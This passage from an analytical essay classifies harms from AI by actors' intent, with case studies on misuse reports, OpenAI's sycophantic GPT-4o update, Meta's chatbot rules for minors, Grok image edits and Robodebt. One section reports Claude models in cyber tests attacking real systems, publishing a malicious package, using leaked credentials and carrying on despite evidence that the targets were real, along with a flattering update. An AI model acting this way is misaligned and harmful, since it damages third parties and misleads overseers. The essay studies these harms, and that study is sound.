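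AI workers can also use this power for other ends. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many were no doubt loyal to him, but they were also about to sell shares whose price would have collapsed with the company. Their threat restored Altman as chief executive, and it is the most effective one AI workers have made collectively.

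Mathematicians have had some success in changing what earns admiration. In summer 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", at which 100 teams would use AI to work on unsolved problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and got the full amount. OpenAI then matched that amount. Several thousand people signed a letter of protest, partly because they feared that AI companies would take credit for talented students' work.

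Tao and a Caltech professor brought the organisers and their critics together, and they agreed on a different contest. Teams would look for new and clearer proofs of old results, and some would then spend two months writing them up with mentors. OpenAI had dropped its sponsorship as the talks began, and Anthropic and the organisers soon parted by mutual agreement. The new contest would have been less useful to a company that mainly wanted headlines about unsolved problems, but a company might also have left to avoid a quarrel. The students kept most of what they wanted, including the 40 hours of frantic work. They would now win respect for making a proof easier to understand, even if the problem had been solved decades earlier.

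## Actors who want to cause harm

A few people would be disappointed if the AI they build or deploy never hurt anyone, whereas a researcher who keeps building it despite her fears would be relieved. Journalists and security companies call people who want to cause harm malicious, but they use the same word for thieves, spies and anyone else who writes hostile software, so we can no longer infer much about motive from it.

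### Malice, means and indifference

In the narrow sense, malice is wanting someone to come to harm for its own sake. The actor may enjoy the suffering, or may think the victim deserves it, as in Anscombe's example of a man who kills to avenge his brother.

Imagining that the civilians are away that day shows whether a bomber intends their deaths, but not whether he is malicious, because the terror bomber may want the deaths only to win the war. The test for malice is whether the actor would be disappointed if he got everything else he wanted but the victims came to no harm.

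Some actors use harm, or the threat of it, as a means to something else. A fraudster who empties a pensioner's account wouldn't mind if her bank refunded her the next day, because he would still have the money. An extortionist would rather collect the ransom than carry out the threat. A state hacker who copies a ministry's files usually hopes that nobody there will notice. Police who frighten people away from a protest would be just as pleased if everyone had lost interest in it.

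A stalker is harder to classify. One man may send his former girlfriend hundreds of messages because he is convinced that she still loves him, and not understand that he is frightening her. Another may send the same messages to frighten her. Only the second man is malicious, though she has good reason to call the police about either.

Terrorist groups mostly kill to win concessions from a government, and many would accept those concessions without killing anyone. But some members may hate the victims so much that no concession would satisfy them.

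A person who wants humanity to end is malicious if his motive is hatred, but his motive may be compassion. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder", who would kill everyone because that is the surest way to end suffering. Such a person would be delighted if the suffering stopped and everybody lived, so he isn't malicious in the narrow sense, but he is still about as dangerous as anyone could be.

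An indifferent actor doesn't want the harm but won't give up much to prevent it. For example, an executive might learn that her chatbot gives dangerous advice and leave it running. She is indifferent if she would make a free fix but not one that cost a million dollars.

### Developers, users and insiders

A malicious developer builds a tool to hurt people, while a malicious user uses an ordinary tool to hurt them. But someone can build a thoroughly harmful tool without malice. "Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are a clear example. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which he said had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Many of these sites charge for the images, and their operators probably want the fees and don't care whether the woman in the picture finds out. A customer who uses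 such an app as advertised isn't misusing it, since misuse means going against the developer's wishes.

The customers' motives vary more. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, sorted harmful uses of AI by the user's goal and put sexual images made without consent in two groups, one for defamation, harassment, revenge and sextortion (extortion using sexual images) and one for voyeurism. A voyeur might be content if the woman never knew, while an extortionist wants payment. A man who sends the pictures to a woman's colleagues because she left him wants to humiliate her, so he is malicious even if he used the same app.

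In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against AI-generated sexual images of children. The main suspect, a Danish man, allegedly made the images and ran the website that distributed them. Europol described the price of access as symbolic, which suggests that money was not his main reason.

An insider can do damage without building or misusing anything, because the project has already given him access. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). He reportedly denied the accusation. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how the company allocated its resources. If he did it, he may have wanted revenge or more computing power for his own research. That December, a paper he had written with colleagues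 won a best paper award at NeurIPS, so he also had much to gain from ordinary success in his field.

An insider might also sabotage a project because he believes it will kill everyone. He would be harming his employer to protect other people. His managers might not be able to tell him from an employee with a grudge, but the same limits on access would guard against both.

### Looking for a malevolent project

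Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, argued that researchers should study how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI. They thought that intentional malice could be a much more serious problem than bugs, and knew of no earlier paper on how such a system might come about. They modeled their approach on computer security, where experts publish weaknesses so that others can fix them. Because attackers could also read this research, Pistono and Yampolskiy said they had left out any details that were useful to an attacker, not obvious, and hard to fix quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before problems.

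The paper lists the kinds of people who might create such an AI, but few of them are malicious in the narrow sense. Militaries want dominance, corporations want a monopoly, and criminals want to avoid responsibility. The list also includes people who ignore precautions because they deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who might build a dangerous system to justify their funding. Doomsday cults and those the paper calls psychopaths come closest to malice, though even the psychopaths want a place in the history books.

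Pistono and Yampolskiy discussed how secret code and a lack of oversight by qualified experts would help a malevolent project. Neither is a reliable sign of malice. Companies keep their code secret to protect their lead, and armies do so to protect their weapons. Pistono and Yampolskiy described both conditions as design mistakes that a well-meaning developer could make. They also acknowledged that publishing the code would let less skilled people make a safe system dangerous.

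They suggested that a malevolent group might try to prevent oversight from existing, for example by spreading doubt about the risks. This would be stronger evidence of intent to harm than merely lacking an oversight board, but a company might do the same to avoid the expense of regulation. It would be stronger evidence still if a project refused oversight that was free, confidential and no threat to its lead.

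### People who would end the world

Émile Torres has tried to work out who would destroy humanity if they could. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that scholars had studied dangerous technologies closely but said little about the people who might use them. Torres argued that a world with many weapons and peaceful inhabitants could be safer than a world with one weapon and warlike inhabitants. Torres also distinguished deliberate harm ("terror") from accidents ("error"), and thought far more people might cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose.

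Suppose everyone on Earth had a button that would kill all of humanity. Torres argued that anyone who pressed it on purpose would have to want everyone else dead and care little about surviving. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it, or at least want their own people to live in it. Torres was especially worried about individuals with private grudges, such as school shooters who kill their classmates and then themselves, because there may be more of them than of any other kind of person who would press the button.

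Some people want to cause mass harm short of human extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguished four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. These aims are largely independent of motive. For example, one person might want to destroy civilisation to save wild animals, and another out of spite.

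Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate the rest. But they conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, because groups with that ambition have always fallen far short of the ability to achieve it. Destroying humanity would be much harder for one person than for a group, but the members of a group usually have to share a motive, and few ideologies could persuade several competent people to help kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three candidates: the belief that the world must end so that a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and the view that reducing suffering is all that matters.

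They wrote in 2023 that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted the last of these. In May 2025, a 25-year-old man who believed that people should not be born without their consent bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He attacked only one building, which supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about ability, but the case shows that someone will act violently on such a philosophy.

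Their argument also depends on the premise that a person who wants to end the world needs a group to do it. If AI can do the work of several specialists, that person has fewer people to persuade, just as the leader of a coup would.

Another objection to Torres's approach is that it directs attention to the wrong people. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, uses the term "Agents of Doom" for those who would bear the most responsibility for a global catastrophe. He points to powerful organisations, such as armies and large companies, that produce the greatest dangers without wanting a catastrophe. Torres thinks we need to deal with both these organisations and the people who want to cause harm. That seems right, since a person with a grudge would probably use something that one of these organisations had built.

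### Malevolent leaders

A leader who wants to cause harm can use an army instead of building a weapon alone. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on leaders who score very high on at least some of four "dark" personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt), and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain).

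Of the four traits, only sadism is malice in the narrow sense. A narcissist who starts a war for glory, for example, would be happy with a bloodless victory. Althaus and Baumann include all four because they tend to occur together and because they think Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed them. Hitler reportedly had men who plotted to kill him filmed as they were executed, and watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann fear that a leader like this with advanced AI could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, or rule permanently. Such a leader might also take more risks, and so be more likely to ignore warnings that an AI was out of control.

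Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the main objection, that political instability and extremist ideologies may have caused both the rise of malevolent dictators and the terrible events they presided over. Historians may also notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann still think personality plausibly makes a substantial difference, at least in autocracies, but they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as great-power war fairly weak.

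Althaus and Baumann would like a test for malevolent traits that a clever person couldn't cheat, so that others could keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. But when very few people have a trait, most of those flagged by even a good test don't have it. Surveillance software that looks for future rebels has the same problem. False alarms would be less of a problem if malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders, as Althaus and Baumann suspect. A ruler who controlled the test, however, could use it to disqualify rivals. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says it thinks the problem could be among the best to work on, but it knows of fewer promising ways to help than with its top priorities.

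### Who misuses AI

Companies that run AI models can see what people ask those models to do, and their reports are the most complete public evidence of who misuses the models. Most of the actors they describe appear to cause harm as a means of getting money, information or political advantage.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and threatened to publish it unless the owners paid. Anthropic also describes six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where a group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. People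 who build missiles intend to destroy things, presumably to win a war.

Fraud was already common a year earlier. The cases Anthropic (2025) reported included a chatbot for romance scams, a shop selling stolen payment cards and a service that created false identities.

OpenAI's recent cases are mostly about propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned accounts promoting a supposed Israeli think tank whose index of national "sovereignty" favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian one mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It hired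 local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They did their research in good faith, so the operation's purpose cannot be inferred from their motives.

In February, Google (2026) reported that private firms around the world had also frequently tried to copy its models, which is ordinary commercial competition by dishonest means. In May, Google said it had for the first time found an attacker with a tool, probably developed with AI, for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker had planned to use the tool widely, but Google thought it might have prevented this. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes that Google's September report covers spies, criminals and propagandists.

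The largest count comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the AI could help, and the damage done or threatened. The share scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though some of the rise may reflect better detection. They included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, and they did not break the total down by motive.

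These reports cover only the people a company caught. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, which leaves out ordinary cases such as a man asking a chatbot to help him write cruel messages to his former wife. Personal malice may therefore be much more common than the reports suggest. People can also download some models and run them privately, where no company can watch. One Chinese weapons researcher was running a model of this kind alongside Claude.

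A company also has to infer motives from what users type, and some users lie. It has an incentive to look vigilant, and its rules affect whom it finds. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in some countries, and all five of its biological cases involved people who had evaded that restriction. A scientist in a permitted country could do similar work without breaking that rule.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in those cases intended harm. Their work could have helped produce medicines or weapons, and the company points out that even the researchers may not know a programme's purpose. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

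Police identify some of the people companies miss, though often only after an attack. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning it. He left notes calling the explosion a "wake-up call" for the country, so he too seems to have used harm as a means to an end.

### How far ability limits motive

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more money and scientific training than most people who want to cause mass death. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, believed that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara intended, and the cult's earlier attempts at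 biological attacks had failed.

Greater ability to cause harm could create a danger without anyone becoming more malicious, because very few people have both the wish and the skill. Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if they could, which is 8,000 people worldwide. If one in 100,000 of them had the means, we would expect 0.08 people with both, so probably none. If better tools gave the means to one in 1,000, we would expect eight. These numbers are invented, and the wish and the skill may not be independent, since someone who wants the world to end may be unlikely to finish a long scientific training.

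In hacking, AI has already weakened this limit. Anthropic reports that individuals now run multi-victim attacks that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic says this sign is no longer reliable. As ability spreads, it becomes harder to infer who an attacker is, and therefore what they want.

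AI has been less helpful with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other could use only the internet.

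Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

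So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Most participants were students working for pay. Someone determined to cause harm might persist for years, but would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This statement concerns experts and does not establish that the current models would help them. No published trial the size of Hong and colleagues' seems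 to have tested novices with the current models.

Safeguards can restore part of the limit. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked requests from one researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu, who could get help only from the weakest models. Anthropic judged that this help was mostly clerical. But the filters let through much of the work on toxins, which could have led to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such research, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

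## Deliberate design, accident and application failure

An AI system can cause harm even if nobody wants it to. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first, and a man having a heart attack waits four hours. A manager may have set the software to put uninsured patients last. An update may have mixed up two columns of data, sending the sickest patients to the back of the queue. Or the hospital may have used software made for scheduling routine appointments. The wait is the same in each case, but to protect the next patient, someone would have to overrule the manager, repair the software or stop using it for emergencies, depending on the cause.

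### Two questions

Did a developer or deployer want the software to behave as it did, and was the software fit for the task?

Harm comes from deliberate design if a developer or deployer wanted the behaviour that caused it, even if they didn't want the harm. For example, a manager who chooses to have software rank patients by insurance may only want fewer unpaid bills, and may hope that nobody gets sicker while waiting. Any resulting harm still comes from deliberate design because he chose the ranking.

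If nobody wanted the behaviour, the failure is an accident if the software was fit for the task and an application failure if it was not. Software that ranked patients well until an update scrambled its data was fit, so its failure was an accident. Software made for routine appointments cannot recognise a heart attack. It can do everything its maker promised and still fail in an emergency room, which is an application failure. As a rough test, fixing every bug would prevent an accident but not an application failure.

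Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, sorted failures of AI systems into impossible tasks, engineering failures and failures that appear after deployment. They think many crime-prediction tools arguably attempt an impossible task. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies the same categories to general-purpose AI, and traces many failures to people mismeasuring or misunderstanding what a model can do. An application failure therefore usually starts with a false belief about the system. If the seller knows the belief is false, the buyer still suffers an application failure, but the seller has acted deliberately.

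The two questions do not cover harm that only a user intends. A nurse who enters false symptoms to move her former husband down the queue is misusing software that works well and that its developer intended for another purpose.

They also leave out harm from the interaction of systems that each work well alone. If every ambulance service in a city uses software that picks the emptiest hospital, they may all pick the same one and overwhelm it. This is a structural risk, since no single service did anything wrong. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a real example, the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) points out that each program was working as intended.

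### Where a developer's bad intent belongs

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to classify risks from AI, but only some have an obvious place for a developer who wants to cause harm.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by cause and by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment. People can make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment can make it dangerous (a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory), or it can become dangerous independently by changing itself. Malicious developers, saboteurs and the makers of military robots make systems dangerous on purpose before deployment, while people who hack a finished system or give it criminal orders do so afterwards. Yampolskiy considered AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind, because its maker could include every other kind of flaw.

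One of his examples fits the grid badly. He lists under mistakes an AI that works as its makers intended but that other people consider malevolent, such as one that the Islamic State built to enforce its religious law. That is deliberate design, because its makers want what it does, even if they sincerely think it is good. The grid also has no obvious place for a company that expects to cause harm but does not intend it.

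Critch and Russell objected that Yampolskiy had assumed a system's creators share a single intention. They proposed asking instead whether one group is mainly accountable for the technology and, if so, whether it expected a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk, and intended harm. If it did intend harm, they ask whether it was acting for a state. Creators who intend harm fall under criminal or state "weaponization". Those who expect harm and allow it for profit or influence show "willful indifference".

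To illustrate indifference, Critch and Russell imagine a company whose automated tests show that it gains users by making them cause problems for one another. Some employees complain, but it never seems like a convenient time to change a profitable strategy, so the practice can continue for years without anyone at the company being cruel.

This approach is weak because it depends on what the creators expected, and people can deliberately avoid finding out about problems. An executive who stops her chatbot's safety tests after three weeks expects less trouble than she would have after eight. Her product might therefore be classed as "worse than expected", just like that of a developer who looked hard for problems and was honestly surprised.

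*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats corporate indifference as something that makes other risks more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category. That makes sense as an account of causes, because an indifferent company does no damage until something else goes wrong. But it can obscure the fact that ignoring a known problem is also a decision.

The largest collection of these classifications is *The AI Risk Repository*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). It classifies 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks by who or what caused them, whether they were intentional, and when they arose. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. It counts 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. 13% arose before deployment and 62% after it.

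These figures show what people worried about when they wrote frameworks, not how often harm occurs, so they don't mean that a third of AI harm is malicious. Slattery and colleagues also count some actions by AI systems as intentional. They define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which includes side effects that someone foresees and accepts, such as the civilian deaths caused by the tactical bomber.

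Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It leaves out developers who intend harm. In misuse, the user intends harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend, while in a mistake it causes such harm without knowing that it will. All three definitions assume that the developer means well. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the measures that would reduce them, and they say their list isn't exhaustive. A developer's safety plan can reasonably concentrate on what a well-meaning developer can do, but it offers little to a regulator who isn't sure that the developer means well.

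François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, come closest to the distinctions used here. They separate the builder's intentions from the user's. In their comparison, a system built to do harm is like a weapon, and a general-purpose system is like a hammer. They also single out "inappropriate deployments", in which people use an immature system or misunderstand what it does. They hold both the builder and the user responsible for these.

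| Classification | A developer who wants harm | A company that expects harm and accepts it | A system unfit for its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, before deployment | No clear place | By mistake |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponisation | Wilful indifference | Usually "worse than expected" |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, usually before deployment | Human, intentional | Usually unintentional |
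| Shah and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered, unless the risk is structural | Usually a mistake |
| François and colleagues | Intentional harm by the builder | No clear place | Inappropriate deployment |

### An accident: Claude models in real computer systems

Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can hack. In one kind of test, a model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

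Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real systems during testing. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

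This was an accident. Anthropic wanted the models to hack, but only inside the test, and it had switched off their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Neither company knew that the machines were online. The tests would have been fit for their purpose if the machines had been disconnected from the internet.

The models' conduct complicates this account. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew that judgement, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. After more tests, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

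Some of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 what the original had seen, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the original's written reasoning during the incident had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model identified it as real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. When a message explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

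Someone hired to break into a house on a film set would have less excuse for continuing each time he met a resident. It is hard to say whether an AI system can be reckless in the same way, but for practical purposes Mythos 5 carried on when it should have stopped. The incident still counts as an accident on the human side, because no developer, deployer or user wanted it. In Google DeepMind's terms, it would be a mistake if the model didn't know it was causing harm and misalignment if it did. Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly enough to include a learned bias, so misalignment is probably the better label.

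Disconnecting the machines would have prevented the accident, but it wouldn't have made the model more careful. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

Anthropic was investigating its own product and has an interest in how people see these incidents. However, its second account is more believable because it was more critical of the models than the first. Anthropic has also agreed to let the evaluation organisation METR investigate independently.

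### An application failure: chatbots and voting rules

Before the American midterm elections of 2026, many people asked chatbots how to vote. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study of seven AI services that used questions from Google's most popular suggested searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

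These companies have no apparent reason to want voters to miss a deadline. The chatbots gave these answers without malfunctioning. They wrote fluent replies, as they usually do, from what they had learned in training and what they found online. That works well for many subjects, but voting rules differ by state and change between elections.

Whether an assistant is fit for a task depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. One that gave misleading answers 5.9% of the time might be good enough for recommending films, but a voter who misses a registration deadline because of a misleading answer may have to wait for the next election. Refusing to answer is safer but leaves voters without the information they asked for, and this affected Spanish speakers more. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared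 with 14% of the same questions in English.

The boundary between application failure and accident is less clear here than in the hospital. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. If a quick repair is enough, Copilot may have been faulty rather than unfit for the task. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

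The companies also had a public warning before the October sample. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that chatbots were starting to answer questions about the midterms, and that a study had found nearly a third of their answers about voting incomplete or outdated. After that, a company that let its chatbot answer such questions had reason to expect errors and was accepting that risk, whether its motive was helpfulness, market share or both.

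### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including bad business ideas and one person's claim to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Using these ratings weakened the influence of other training that had kept flattery under control. Two years earlier, Critch and Russell had imagined a similar case, in which an email assistant learns from users' approval and gradually makes them more anxious, to its makers' regret.

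OpenAI wanted a model that people liked. It doesn't seem to have wanted one that flattered them this much, because it had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models. But some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its other tests and a small user trial looked good. It gave those results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

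The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, which gave OpenAI a commercial incentive to release the update. That doesn't show that anyone chose flattery to bring users back. The excessive flattery was an accident, but it followed from two deliberate decisions, to reward the model for winning approval and to overrule the testers. Researchers had already shown that training on people's preferences can make models sycophantic, so the company should have been better prepared.

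### Meta's rules on chatbots and minors

Unlike OpenAI, whose written rules forbade what its model did, Meta had permitted its chatbots' behaviour in writing. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

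Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. But the rules separated what a chatbot may say to a child from what it may not, so somebody must have thought about where the limit should be. That makes oversight a less convincing explanation than it would be for one bad example in a long document.

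But permitting something isn't the same as wanting it, and the document itself said its standards weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". What the company wanted from chatbots in general is better evidence of its motive. Horwitz reported that, according to two people who were there, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on this. If the account is right, Zuckerberg wanted chatbots that people would enjoy talking to, which is an ordinary commercial motive. The people who wrote and approved the rules then decided how much risk to children was acceptable in pursuing it.

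Meta also had reason to know about the risk. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and that employees had raised concerns. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but tightened some controls. The rule allowing romantic conversations apparently stayed in the document for months afterwards. Allowing these conversations was therefore deliberate design, although there is no evidence that anyone at Meta wanted a child to come to harm.

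### Grok's image edits

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for anyone to edit a posted photograph with Grok, the AI model made by its sister company xAI. Many users asked Grok to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes without their consent, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

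This was misuse only if xAI objected to it. The users chose the victims and typed the requests, which suggests misuse. xAI's terms prohibited pornographic images of real people, and Elon Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but written terms are weak evidence of what a developer wants.

xAI, which had already drawn criticism for edits to Grok's instructions on political subjects, had sold Grok as less restricted than its competitors. In August 2025 it gave its video generator a "spicy" setting, and The Verge reported that this had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a tester who hadn't asked for nudity. CNN later reported, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. In early January, when the bikini edits were already spreading, he replied to some of them with laughing emojis.

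On January 9, X restricted the public editing feature to paying customers, and a few days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothes. The company pointed out that charging for the feature would make offenders easier to identify, but it also meant that X would earn money from any abuse that continued. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. That may have been true, but most complaints concerned women and girls in underwear or swimwear.

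The users who wanted to humiliate someone were malicious, and others probably thought it was a joke. xAI deliberately built an image editor with few limits, which made the abuse easy. Nobody has shown that the company wanted the images of children, and it had strong reasons not to. Calling all of this "misuse" would blame the users and leave out the company's choices.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare, by comparing what they had told the welfare agency with their tax office records. The government was not competing for customers. The software did simple arithmetic and wasn't AI in the modern sense, but the scheme raises the same questions about automated decisions, and investigators have documented it far better than any company's chatbot.

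Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records mostly covered a whole year, so the scheme divided the year's income evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then lost her job. The scheme would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight. Although she had truthfully reported no income while unemployed, she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight and to owe the government money. She would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years before. The method worked for people with a steady income, which many people on welfare don't have.

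The facts so far describe an application failure, but a royal commission found in 2023 that some officials had known about the problem from the beginning. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages this way might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet said no change in the law was necessary. The commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the promised savings depended on averaging. It also found that the minister at the time, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Both disputed the findings against them.

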